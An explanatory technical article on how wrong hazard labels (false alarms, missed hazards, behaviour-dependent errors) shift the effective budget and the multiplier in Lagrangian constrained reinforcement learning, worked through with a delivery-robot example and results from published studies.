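# How wrong cost labels affect Lagrangian constrained reinforcement learning

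## How do hazard labels steer Lagrangian training?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy (the rule by which it picks actions) to earn more. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which usually counts hazardous events such as collisions. The aim is to find the policy that earns the most reward while keeping its expected cost under a fixed limit. Lagrangian methods, a widely used family of algorithms for this problem, enforce the limit with a penalty that they adjust automatically during training. They all depend on cost labels, which are records, made by a sensor, a person or a model, of whether a hazard occurred. Training has no other access to the hazards, so mistakes in the labels become mistakes in the constraint.

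### The constrained problem

Take a delivery robot whose operator tolerates five collisions per hundred trips. The robot earns reward for prompt deliveries. A trip with a collision costs 1 and any other trip costs 0, so the expected cost of a policy is simply its collision rate, and the budget d is 0.05. The standard formal model for such a task is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, a reward function, and a cost function with its budget. Write J_R(π) for the expected total reward of a policy π and J_C(π) for its expected total cost. The problem is:

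maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

One alternative is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for every collision. The usual objection, given in Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that even with a penalty of 100, an agent may choose to collide if it expects more reward elsewhere. A budget sets the tolerable number of collisions directly, but it limits only the average, so any single trip can still end in a collision.

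Lagrangian methods turn the constrained problem back into an unconstrained one by putting a price on cost. The price is the multiplier λ, which is never negative:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

The policy changes so as to raise L. The multiplier changes by a separate rule, the dual update, in which η is a step size:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(labelled cost − d))

The Lagrange multiplier rises when cost is above the budget and falls when cost is below it. Textbooks write this update with the true cost J_C, but a training program can only use the average of its labels.

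Lagrangian methods adjust the multiplier during training because nobody knows the right value in advance. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) trained policies on eight simulated robot tasks with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10. Policies trained with low values exceeded the cost limit, high values sacrificed reward, and the best value varied with the task and the limit. They also ran the dual update at two limits per task, ten times each. The average final cost was within the limit in 12 of the 16 settings and exceeded it by at most 11% in the other four. Their simulators compute every cost exactly, so this much variation occurs even when no labels are wrong.

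### One round of training

The most common version is PPO-Lagrangian, which adds a multiplier to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. In an example with invented numbers, the robot can choose between two routes. The short route runs through a crowded corridor and earns 0.2 more reward per trip than the long one, but it leads to a collision on 10 trips in 100. The long route is quiet and leads to a collision on 2 trips in 100. At the start, the robot takes each route half the time. A round of training then goes like this.

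1. The robot makes a batch of trips under its current policy.
2. A labeller marks each trip 1 or 0. If every label is right, the average is 0.06.
3. Two learned predictors, called critics, estimate future reward and future cost. From the cost critic comes the cost advantage, A_C(s, a) = Q_C(s, a) − V_C(s): the expected cost after action a in state s, minus the expected cost from that state when the policy chooses as it usually does. For the short route this is 0.10 − 0.06 = +0.04, and for the long route −0.04. The reward advantages, A_R, are +0.1 and −0.1.
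4. The policy shifts towards actions with a high combined advantage, (A_R − λA_C)/(1 + λ). The short route stays attractive as long as 0.1 exceeds 0.04λ, that is, while λ is below 2.5.
5. The average label exceeds the budget by 0.01, so the dual update raises λ by 0.01η.

In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) keep separate critics for reward and cost because λ may change quickly. They also introduced the division by 1 + λ, which stops a large multiplier from causing extreme changes in the policy. But it also leaves reward with almost no influence when the multiplier is very large. At λ = 99, the weight on reward is one hundredth. The order of the policy and multiplier updates varies, which makes a difference of one round of delay. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, a guide to an open-source library of safe reinforcement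 learning algorithms, puts the multiplier update after the policy update, while OmniSafe's code runs it first.

If the rounds continue smoothly, λ climbs to 2.5, where the extra reward of the short route equals the penalty for its extra collisions. The robot then sends 37.5% of its trips through the corridor and has five collisions per hundred trips. In real runs, the multiplier accumulates past violations and tends to overshoot, so the cost can oscillate around the budget.

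### Level and differences

The labels affect this round in two ways. Their average level moves the multiplier in step 5, and their differences between actions determine, through the cost advantages, what the policy learns to avoid in steps 3 and 4. Either the average or the differences can be wrong while the other is right. The following examples show the robot trained on labels from three labellers, with all figures in collisions per hundred trips.

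| | Correct labels | Two false collisions added on either route | Errors that depend on the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled rate, short / long route | 10 / 2 | 12 / 4 | 4 / 8 |
| Labelled average at the start | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Labelled cost advantage of the short route at the start | +4 | +4 | −2 |
| Final share of trips on the short route | 37.5% | 12.5% | 100% |
| Final labelled rate | 5 | 5 | 4 |
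| Final true rate | 5 | 3 | 10 |

In the middle column, an oversensitive bump sensor adds the same number of false collisions everywhere. The policy still learns correctly which route is dangerous, and λ still settles at 2.5. But false collisions use up two fifths of the budget, so the robot keeps to three real collisions per hundred, its effective budget, and gives up deliveries unnecessarily.

The case in the last column is worse and harder to notice. People in the corridor block the camera, so the labeller misses six of every ten collisions there, while a rough ramp on the long route sets off six false ones. At the start the two errors cancel, so the labelled average of 6 is correct and the first dual update is the same as with correct labels. But the cost advantages have the wrong sign. Both the reward and the penalty now favour the corridor, and the robot moves there entirely. The labelled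 cost then drops below the budget and λ falls to zero. The training log shows the constraint as easily satisfied, even though the robot collides at twice the permitted rate.

The separation is visible in software. One option in OmniSafe's data buffer subtracts the batch average from all cost advantages before the policy update, so any amount that is equal across actions disappears at that point. The code does not rescale the spread of the cost advantages, as it does for rewards, and labels that exaggerate the differences between actions therefore still push the policy harder. (A constant error on every time step can also create false differences, if some actions make episodes longer than others.)

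In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) come close to isolating the level. They used CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, to compare frames from simulated driving with descriptions of danger. They added the average danger score over each round to the dual update and left the cost that trained the policy unchanged. Their algebra shows that when such an average varies linearly with the cost, the extra term amounts to a shift in the budget. Averaging also discards the order of events within the round, so even a perfect crash indicator could not give advance warning this way. In their racing task the shift was about 0.0012 on a budget of 25, and the term never changed the multiplier's direction of movement across 189 runs. The effect was this small in large part because they gave the score little weight, but the algebra holds at any weight.

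### Kinds of label error

A hazard that the labeller marks as safe is a missed hazard, or false negative. A safe event that the labeller marks as a hazard is a false alarm, or false positive. Suppose the robot makes 1,000 trips, exactly on budget:

| | Labelled as a collision | Labelled as safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 40 | 10 missed hazards | 50 |
| No collision | 38 false alarms | 912 | 950 |
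| Total | 78 | 922 | 1,000 |

The miss rate m is the share of real hazards that go unrecorded, here 10 of 50, or 20%. The false-alarm rate f is the share of safe events that the labeller flags, here 38 of 950, or 4%. The true hazard rate p is 5%, but the rate of positive labels q is 7.8%, so a robot whose true hazard rate equals its budget appears to exceed it by more than half. Because hazards are rare in most tasks worth constraining, even a small f can produce many false alarms relative to the number of real hazards. In this table, almost half of the recorded collisions are false, although the labeller classifies about 95% of all trips correctly.

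When a labeller gives a score instead of a yes or no, calibration also matters, meaning how well the level of the score matches the actual frequency or amount of harm. For example, a model might score one kind of trip 0.2 and another 0.4, when 5% and 10% of them, respectively, end in a collision. The model ranks the trips correctly but scores both at four times their true collision rate. Correct ranking is enough for some uses of a learned harm score, but the dual update compares the score's level with the cost limit d.

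The other distinction is what the errors depend on. The probability of a fixed-rate error depends only on whether a hazard occurred, so the same m and f apply in every situation and under every policy, and they only need to be measured once. Behaviour-dependent errors are more common in some situations or after some actions, so their overall rate changes as the policy changes. The robot with the blocked camera is an example. Comparing total collisions with total labels at the start of training would have shown an exact match, but the totals would have stopped matching as the robot moved into the corridor.

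### Where labels come from

Simulators usually supply the cost at every step. Outside a simulator, someone has to produce it, and the common sources differ in which part of the cost information they provide well.

Sensors and safety monitors record events. In the driving benchmarks that Tetteh and Fleming describe, cost becomes nonzero only at the moment of contact, so approaching a barrier looks as safe as driving on an open road until the cost critic has learned otherwise. A monitor may provide even less information. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026) uses records that show only whether a monitor halted an episode, so its method has to spread that single label over the individual steps. The share of halted episodes gives the overall level of cost more or less directly, but the differences in cost between actions have to be inferred.

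The same holds when people approve or reject whole episodes. Such judgements are attractive because a cost function that reflects human values is difficult to write by hand, as *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) argues. In *TraCeS*, Low, Gong and Kumar (2025) turn approvals into a cost for each step. Their model predicts the probability that an episode has not yet broken the rules, as a product of one factor per step, each between 0 and 1. The cost of a step is the negative logarithm of its factor, so it is zero when the factor is 1 and large when the step makes a violation much more likely. If at least 90% of episodes should be acceptable, the budget is −log 0.9, or about 0.105, and PPO-Lagrangian can run as usual. Low and colleagues warn that these costs are useful stand-ins and need not match the hidden true ones. They also retrain the model periodically,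 because a changed policy produces episodes unlike those the model learned from. Their main experiments compute the approvals from the simulator's true cost. Their one study with human labels was small, and people judged whether a simulated runner fell in 100 episodes per training run.

Comparisons have the opposite weakness, because they show which of two episodes was safer but not how safe either one was. Two dangerous episodes can produce the same answer as two harmless ones. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) therefore uses comparisons to order episodes and adds yes-or-no labels on a random sample for calibration. Its experiments deliberately use the benchmark's own cost function as the labeller, to keep labeller error out of the results. *OSIL* (2026) trains a cost model on the assumption that episodes people rejected have higher costs than episodes drawn from the whole dataset. This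 is probably true on average, but any particular pair may violate it. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that an agent can learn a nearly optimal constrained policy from binary human judgements alone. However, the leading term in its bound on the number of questions grows as 1/ε⁸, where ε is the tolerated error, so halving ε multiplies that term by 256.

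Language models can also assign the hazard labels. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is an early example in which the safety rule is written in ordinary English. One language model condenses the rule, and another converts both the rule and a text description of the agent's situation into vectors. If the similarity of the two vectors exceeds a threshold T, the step costs 1, and otherwise 0. These predicted costs replace the true ones throughout training, in both the critic and the dual update. A lower T catches more hazards but raises more false alarms. Because the label depends on how a situation is described, its errors are likely to cluster in particular situations, which would make them behaviour-dependent.

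## Which constraint is enforced when labels are flipped at fixed rates?

Fixed-rate errors are the simplest to analyse because the miss rate m and the false-alarm rate f do not depend on the policy. A few lines of algebra then give the limit that training actually enforces on true hazards.

### The effective budget

A positive label can arise in two ways. Either a hazard occurs, at rate p, and the labeller catches it, with probability 1 − m, or no hazard occurs and the labeller raises a false alarm, with probability f. Adding the two gives the rate of positive labels:

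q = (1 − m)p + f(1 − p) = f + (1 − f − m)p

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, use the same formula for rewards. Plotted against p, q is a straight line that starts at f, where no hazards occur, and has a slope of 1 − f − m. Training holds q to the budget, so q ≤ d, and solving for p gives the effective budget:

p ≤ (d − f)/(1 − f − m)

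The formula requires f + m < 1, meaning that the labeller is more likely to flag a real hazard than a safe event. At f + m = 1, the labels carry no information about hazards. If f + m > 1, the inequality reverses, so an upper limit on positive labels becomes a lower limit on real hazards. This is unlikely to happen by accident when hazards are rare. If f is 3%, the labeller would have to miss more than 97% of hazards.

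The table applies the formula to the delivery robot, which has a budget of 5% and can take either the crowded corridor (10 collisions per hundred trips) or the quiet route (2 per hundred).

| False-alarm rate f | Miss rate m | Effective budget | Final share of trips through the corridor | Final multiplier λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5% | 37.5% | 2.5 |
| 0 | 40% | 8.3% | 79% | 4.2 |
| 3% | 10% | 2.3% | 4% | 2.9 |
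| 6% | 10% | none | no policy complies | no final value |

If a camera misses 40% of collisions and never reports a false one, the robot collides on 8.3% of trips while the logged rate is exactly 5%. A labeller with f = 3% and m = 10% labels 97% of safe trips and 90% of collisions correctly, but it cuts the effective collision budget by more than half, and the robot almost stops using the corridor. At f = 6%, even a robot that never collided would have six collisions logged per hundred trips, so no policy can satisfy the constraint and λ keeps rising.

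The constraint can become impossible to satisfy well before f reaches d, because most tasks have some hazard rate that no policy can get below. For this robot, it is the 2% of the quiet route. With m = 10%, any false-alarm rate above about 3.3% pushes the effective budget under 2%. For the labeller that produced 38 false alarms in 1,000 trips, with f = 4% and m = 20%, the effective budget is already too low, at 1.3%. A robot that used only the quiet route would still appear to collide on 5.5% of its trips.

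The closest published parallel comes from classification. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (Yao, Rava and colleagues, 2021) studies classifiers that must keep one serious error, such as missing a disease, below a set rate while making as few errors of the other kind as possible. In one of its examples, put in medical terms, 15% of the people labelled as diseased are healthy. Whenever the classifier correctly clears one of these people, the result is counted as a missed case, and these apparent misses use up most of the 5% allowance. The cut-off that gives a labelled miss rate of 5% therefore has a true miss rate of only about 0.6%, and the classifier flags about 70% of healthy people, against 36% with correct labels. Ignoring the noise always errs on the side of caution in the setting the paper analyses, but it can err in either direction in constrained reinforcement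 learning, because hazards labelled as safe loosen the budget.

### When false alarms and misses cancel

The effective budget equals the intended one when (d − f)/(1 − f − m) = d, which simplifies to:

f(1 − d) = m·d

For a policy exactly on budget, the left side is how often false alarms occur, and the right side is how often hazards are missed. If the two are equal, the labelled rate is correct at that one point. With d = 5%, a miss rate of 40% needs a false-alarm rate of 2.1% to offset it.

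Away from the budget, the logged collision rate is still wrong. With those two error rates, a robot that collides on 10% of its trips has a logged rate of 7.9%, and one that collides on 2% has a logged rate of 3.3%. Both logged rates are closer to the budget than the true rates, so the dual update moves λ in the right direction but more slowly than it should. Training still ends at the intended limit.

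The condition also implies that when hazards are rare, false alarms move the effective budget more than misses do. Starting from correct labels, one percentage point of false alarms moves it (1 − d)/d times as far as one percentage point of misses, which is 19 times as far at d = 5% and 99 times at d = 1%. At d = 1%, there are 99 safe events for every hazard, so a false-alarm rate of 0.3% offsets a miss rate of 30%. False alarms lower reward, however, whereas misses allow more real hazards.

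For the same reason, overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether a labeller can be used to enforce a constraint. If one event in a hundred is a hazard, a labeller that never flags anything is 99% accurate, yet every policy appears to comply under its labels. A labeller that catches every hazard but raises false alarms on 1% of safe events is also about 99% accurate, and with d = 1% it leaves an effective budget of zero.

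### Labels on every step

Many tasks count hazardous steps instead of hazardous trips. A common benchmark setting has episodes of 1,000 steps and a budget of 25. If the labeller judges each step separately, the expected errors add up over the T steps of an episode. Write C for the expected number of truly hazardous steps:

labelled total = fT + (1 − f − m)C

effective budget = (d − fT)/(1 − f − m)

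A budget of 25 per episode is a rate of 2.5%, and the false-alarm rate has to be small compared with that. In an episode with no hazards, a false-alarm rate of 2.5% produces 25 false alarms, which use up the whole budget. At 1%, false alarms take 10 of the 25, leaving an effective budget of about 15 if the labeller misses nothing.

The requirement becomes far stricter if a single flagged step is enough to mark a whole trip as a collision. Suppose that errors on different steps are independent and that a trip takes 1,000 steps. A sensor that errs on one safe step in a thousand then flags 63% of collision-free trips, since 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63. To keep f for whole trips below 5%, the sensor must raise fewer than one false alarm in about 19,500 steps. (Misses become less common under this rule, because a collision that lasts several steps gives the sensor several chances.)

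### The same trade-offs, at a different point

If all episodes have the same length, flipping labels at fixed rates provably changes only the level of real risk the robot ends up with, not how much reward it can earn at each level.

Write J̃_C(π) for the labelled cost of a policy π. For every policy,

J̃_C(π) = fT + (1 − f − m)J_C(π)

and f, m and T are the same numbers each time. (Labels on whole trips are the case T = 1.) Since the slope is positive, a policy with a lower true cost also has a lower labelled cost. The policies whose labelled cost is at most d are therefore exactly those whose true cost is at most the effective budget, d′. The errors do not touch the reward. So the best policy under wrong labels and budget d is also the best policy under correct labels and budget d′. Varying d from low to high produces the same series of best policies with either set of labels.

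The Lagrangian changes in a similarly simple way. Let λ̃ be the multiplier in training with wrong labels. Then

J_R − λ̃(J̃_C − d) = J_R − λ̃(1 − f − m)(J_C − d′)

This is the Lagrangian of the correctly labelled problem with budget d′ and multiplier λ = λ̃(1 − f − m). Wrong labels shrink the penalty for each real hazard, and the dual update compensates by raising the multiplier to λ/(1 − f − m). For the robot whose camera misses 40% of collisions, the multiplier is 2.5/0.6 ≈ 4.2 instead of 2.5.

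For the robot, the correct multiplier is 2.5 at any budget between 2% and 10%, because it always trades the same two routes against each other. Most tasks offer more choices, so the correct multiplier depends on the budget. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that the Lagrangian method achieves the same reward as solving the constrained problem directly, as long as some policy meets the constraint with room to spare. It also proves that the best achievable reward is a concave function of the constraint level, so each equal tightening reduces the reward by at least as much as the one before. The multiplier is the slope of that function. False alarms tend to raise λ̃ because they move training to a steeper part of the curve and also shrink the penalty. Misses shrink the penalty too, but they move training to a flatter part, so λ̃ may end up higher or lower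 than with correct labels. An unusual multiplier is therefore not enough to identify which kind of error caused it.

Suppose instead that the penalty stays fixed during training, with the operator charging the robot 3 per labelled collision. With correct labels, 3 exceeds 2.5 and the robot keeps to the quiet route. With m = 40%, a real collision adds only 1.8 to the expected charge, and the robot sends every trip through the corridor. False alarms have little effect here. At f = 6% and m = 0, a real collision still adds 2.82, and the robot stays on the quiet route. An adaptive multiplier automatically compensates for the reduced penalty, but it does so by comparing the labels with a budget, and false alarms distort that comparison.

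*Noise-tolerant fair classification* (Lamy, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) proved a related result for classifiers that must treat groups similarly. If the group labels are wrong at fixed rates, only the permitted difference between groups needs to change. Neither result covers errors that depend on behaviour. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), which trained language models with faulty verifiers, found that the damage from such errors depended on how they distorted learning as well as on their average rate.

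### When episodes vary in length

If a policy can influence how long an episode lasts, fT is no longer the same for every policy, and the proof fails. The labelled cost includes f times the expected number of steps, so the Lagrangian subtracts λ̃f for every step, hazardous or not. The agent can reduce this penalty from false alarms by finishing sooner.

Suppose the robot needs 200 steps for the corridor and 400 for the quiet route, and its sensor labels every step. The sensor catches every collision, each of which lasts one step, and raises a false alarm on one safe step in 2,000 (0.05%). Per hundred trips, that adds about 10 false alarms in the corridor and 20 on the quiet route. The labelled totals are then 20 for the corridor and 22 for the quiet route, so the more dangerous route looks safer. Both totals exceed the budget of 5 per hundred trips, so λ rises, and the growing penalty leads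 the robot to choose the corridor. The order of the two routes reverses once the false-alarm rate exceeds 0.04% per step. Although the sensor's error rates are the same at every step on both routes, the errors per trip depend on the robot's behaviour, because a longer route gives the sensor more steps to mislabel.

Learned rewards can cause the same distortion. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) examined imitation learning, in which an agent earns reward for resembling an expert. One popular form of this reward is mostly negative early in training, and agents commonly end the episode to avoid further penalties instead of learning to imitate. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls this termination bias and attributes it to the implicit reward of zero at the end of an episode. *Learning Optimal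 Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) makes the more general point that adding a constant to every reward can change which policies are best when episodes vary in length.

Kostrikov and colleagues removed the bias by adding an artificial state that the agent enters after the episode ends and learning a reward for that state. The equivalent for costs would be to add a cost of f for each unused step up to the time limit, so that every episode again has the same expected number of false alarms, except that steps with real hazards cannot produce them. This correction requires knowing f. Misses need no correction because they only scale down the count of real hazards. The problem does not appear in benchmarks where every episode runs to its full length.

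### Why flipped rewards do less harm

With an ordinary reward and no constraint, fixed-rate errors are much less serious. If they shift and shrink every policy's expected reward by the same amounts, the policy with the highest expected reward is still the best one, though the learner may need more data to find it. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2018) analyses a learner that rescales flipped rewards to undo the average error. The upper bound on the number of samples this learner needs grows as 1/(1 − e₊ − e₋)², where e₊ and e₋ are the two flip rates. If the rates sum to 40%, the bound is 2.8 times as high as with correct rewards.

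Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, reached a similar conclusion for language models. In the training they studied, the model writes several answers to each problem and a verifier marks each answer 1 or 0. An algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) subtracts the group's average mark from each answer's mark, divides by the group's standard deviation σ, and reinforces answers with a positive result. Suppose the verifier accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones at fixed rates. The quantity that matters is then

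J = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of right answers rejected)

which statisticians call Youden's index and which corresponds to 1 − f − m. After GRPO's subtraction and division, right answers score J/σ higher than wrong ones on average. In the simplest version of the theory, the share b of wrong answers then changes as

db/dt = −η(J/σ)b²(1 − b)²

Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J alone determines the direction. If the verifier is better than chance (J > 0), wrong answers eventually die out, and the verifier's errors mainly change how long that takes. If J is negative, wrong answers take over.

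To test this, Rad and colleagues trained a model with three billion parameters on about 10,000 Python problems and flipped the verifier's marks at random. The untrained model solved 12.8% of the test problems. The results after two passes through the data, averaged over five runs, were:

| J | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Test problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
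| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The change of direction at J = 0 is clear. The theory also predicts that all verifiers with J > 0 lead to the same final accuracy, but two passes are too few to confirm this. The two rows with J = 0.3 differ, which the theory can explain by the difference in σ. When the model gets most answers wrong, a verifier that rejects 70% of right answers marks nearly every answer 0, so σ is small and the same J gives a stronger signal. At the starting accuracy, the formula gives this verifier a J/σ more than twice that of the verifier that accepts 70% of wrong answers.

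*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) checked the prediction with the natural errors of weak software tests. Wrong answers did not multiply in any of its three groups of experiments, but in two groups the share of wrongly accepted answers stayed flat instead of shrinking. Gupta and Joshi report other exceptions, with random errors lowering final accuracy when training time is limited or when a penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour. The analysis by Rad and colleagues explains the effect of the penalty. Training stops where the penalty balances the reward signal, and a smaller J weakens that signal.

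A constraint is a more basic exception, because the dual update compares the labels with a fixed number. As with OmniSafe's centred cost advantages, subtracting an average removes a constant rate of false alarms from the policy update only. *SafeDojo* (2026), a method for training robot-control models in a learned simulator, compares costs within each group when it updates the policy, but it adjusts the multiplier by how far the costs of the whole batch exceed the limit. The same applies to *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), which uses yes-or-no costs and lets the user set a limit on how often each behaviour may occur. (Dividing by the standard deviation also means that the multiplier no longer changes by exactly 1/(1 − f − m) in such algorithms, since label errors alter the spread of the costs as well.)

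J is therefore a poor measure of how much a labeller distorts a constraint. With f = 6% and m = 0, J is 0.94. A verifier with those error rates would barely slow the training of a language model, but if it supplied the cost labels for a budget of 5%, no policy could comply. With f = 2.1% and m = 40%, J is only 0.58, yet the effective budget is almost exactly the intended 5%. Longer training helps with flipped rewards, but with flipped cost labels it only brings the policy closer to the effective budget.

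## When does the multiplier grow without limit?

The multiplier λ stops rising only if some policy can bring the labelled cost down to the budget. False alarms can make that impossible. Even when a safe policy exists, λ can rise forever if training uses labels that do not reveal the hazard.

### The Slater condition

Convergence proofs for Lagrangian methods usually assume that at least one policy meets the constraint with room to spare. This is the Slater condition:

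J_C(π̄) ≤ d − ξ for some policy π̄ and some ξ > 0

The number ξ is the slack of π̄. *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026), which studies teams of agents with shared limits, treats the condition as standard. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) call it mild in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*, because designers usually know of some policy that satisfies the constraint with some slack.

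They also prove that the slack limits the multiplier. If π* is the best policy within the budget and λ* is the optimal multiplier, then

λ* ≤ (J_R(π*) − J_R(π̄)) / ξ

Because constrained reinforcement learning has no duality gap, the highest value that any policy can give the Lagrangian at λ* is J_R(π*). The safe policy π̄ gives it at least J_R(π̄) + λ*ξ, so J_R(π̄) + λ*ξ ≤ J_R(π*), which rearranges to the bound λ* ≤ (J_R(π*) − J_R(π̄))/ξ. At any higher multiplier, the reduction in penalty from switching to π̄ would outweigh the lost reward.

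For the delivery robot, π̄ is the quiet route, with 2 collisions per hundred trips and a slack of 3 points. The best policy within the budget earns 0.075 more per trip than the quiet route. The bound is therefore 0.075/0.03 = 2.5, which equals the robot's multiplier.

Suppose every policy exceeds the budget by at least some amount e > 0. Each increase of 1 in λ then lowers the best achievable Lagrangian by at least e. The dual update searches for the λ that minimizes this value, but no such λ exists. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* therefore gives an infeasible problem the value minus infinity. Because no policy can have a negative number of hazards, a budget of d = 0 always fails the Slater condition, even with perfect labels, and the dual update can never lower λ.

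### Slack under wrong labels

Let p̄ be the true hazard rate of the safest policy. With fixed-rate errors, its labelled rate is f + (1 − f − m)p̄, so its labelled slack is

d − f − (1 − f − m)p̄

Suppose the operator makes the quiet route safer, so that 1 trip in 100 there ends in a collision, and keeps the budget at 5%. The corridor still has 10 collisions per 100 trips and earns 0.2 more reward per trip than the quiet route. The bounds in the table use this 0.2, the largest possible reward gap between two policies, because label errors do not change it.

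| False-alarm rate f | Miss rate m | Labelled slack, in points | Bound on the multiplier | Final multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.00 | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| 0 | 10% | 4.10 | 4.9 | 2.5 |
| 3% | 10% | 1.13 | 17.7 | 2.6 |
| 4% | 10% | 0.14 | 143 | 2.6 |
| 5% | 10% | −0.85 | none | no final value |

A false-alarm rate of 3% raises the bound 3.5-fold, and the slack runs out at about 4.1%. Below that rate, the robot's final multiplier λ hardly changes, because the robot is still trading off the same two routes. An ordinary-looking λ is therefore not evidence that any slack remains. In tasks with more choices, λ could start rising at a lower false-alarm rate.

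At f = 5%, a robot that uses only the quiet route still exceeds the budget by 0.85 points in the log. The dual update adds 0.0085η in every round, so λ grows linearly. Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, prove a general form of this. Each update raises λ by at least η(cost − d), since clipping at zero can only add to it. Summing over K rounds gives

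average cost − d ≤ (λ_K − λ_0)/(ηK)

A persistent excess over the cost limit makes λ grow at least linearly, so if λ grows more slowly, the long-run average cost meets the limit. But when the cost comes from labels, this guarantee covers only the labelled cost.

Linear growth can also be too slow to notice. Shmueli and Shperberg trained teams on simulated battles with a very small step size and a limit of zero casualties, under which λ can only rise. After 100,000 interactions, λ had reached only 0.025 to 0.54 on the five maps where they report it.

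### How a large multiplier changes the policy

As λ grows, the penalty outweighs the reward and the policy minimises labelled cost. If the errors occur at fixed rates and episodes have equal length, this also minimises real hazards, so task performance suffers but safety does not.

Whether λ keeps growing then depends on whether inactivity stops the false alarms. Suppose f is 5%, the robot may decline jobs, and a declined job counts as a trip without a collision. The robot can then meet the budget by declining about one job in seven and taking the quiet route for the rest, so λ settles. But a sensor that labels every time step still raises false alarms while the robot is parked. If those alone exceed the budget, λ grows without limit even though the robot has stopped working.

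Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) deliberately made the multiplier diverge in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a simulated video-game character to reach a goal, and for the first 7.5 million of 10 million steps they required it never to touch the ground, which was impossible. The multiplier rose throughout that period, the critic's error diverged and performance collapsed. Their labels were correct, but too many false alarms would create the same kind of impossible constraint.

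In another of the paper's experiments, five constraints were feasible together. The agent learned to satisfy all five but completely failed to reach the goal. An agent can therefore fail at its task even when the constraints are feasible.

Shmueli and Shperberg tested the effect of the multiplier's size more directly. Their method, CA-MAMBA, trains a team of agents in a world model, which is a simulator learned from experience. In one task, eight soldiers in the game StarCraft fight eight enemies, and the cost is the number of soldiers lost. If enemies remain at the end, the survivors normally count as lost too, so avoiding the fight costs 8. The method rescales the reward and cost advantages to the same spread, so that at a multiplier of 1, called parity, they have equal weight. With a limit of zero losses, six ways of setting the multiplier gave these averages over three runs each:

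| Rule for the multiplier | Final multiplier | Cost | Battles won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0 | 0 | 5.28 | 63% |
| Dual update on cost predicted by the world model | 0.22 | 2.49 | 95% |
| Dual update on measured cost | 0.54 | 2.05 | 95% |
| Fixed at 1 | 1 | 1.75 | 97% |
| Fixed at 5 | 5 | 8.00 | 0% |
| PID control on measured cost | 8.28 | 8.00 | 0% |

At five times parity, the agents learned to avoid combat until time ran out. They won no battles and incurred the highest cost in the table. The ordinary dual update uses the accumulated excess cost. PID control, the method of Stooke and colleagues, adds terms for the current excess and its rate of change. Once an episode's cost reached 8, the term for the current excess alone was 8, and the multiplier passed 8 within 600 interactions. The multiplier then stayed high because avoiding combat kept the cost at its maximum.

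Shmueli and Shperberg attribute the failure to a large multiplier before the world model had learned the task. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes a milder form of the problem, in which an initial multiplier that is too large slows learning. The experiment covers one battle with correct casualty counts. It is good evidence of what an excessive multiplier can do to a policy, but not of how often label errors make the multiplier excessive.

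### When λ diverges and behaviour stays unsafe

In CA-MAMBA, the dual update uses the measured cost of real episodes, while the policy learns from costs that the world model predicts. Shmueli and Shperberg use a two-action example to show how this can fail. The safe action has reward 0 and cost 0, the unsafe action has reward 1 and cost 1, and the budget is 0. The world model's training data contained no example of the hazard, so the model predicts a cost of 0 for both actions.

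1. The policy compares 0 − λ·0 with 1 − λ·0 and chooses the unsafe action.
2. The measured cost is 1, so the dual update raises λ by η.
3. The policy makes the same comparison again. The higher λ still multiplies zero, so nothing changes.

λ grows forever and the agent takes the unsafe action every time. The same happens with a budget of 5%, although the safe action then has 5 points of slack and the optimal multiplier is only 1. A diverging multiplier is therefore not proof that the constraint is infeasible.

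If the policy's cost labels have the wrong sign, raising λ pushes the policy toward the more harmful behavior. Suppose the original robot with the blocked camera still learns from labels that make the corridor look safer than the quiet route, but the operator bases the dual update on correct repair records. The robot still moves into the corridor, the records show 10 collisions per hundred trips, and λ rises by 0.05η per round. Each rise strengthens the robot's preference for the corridor.

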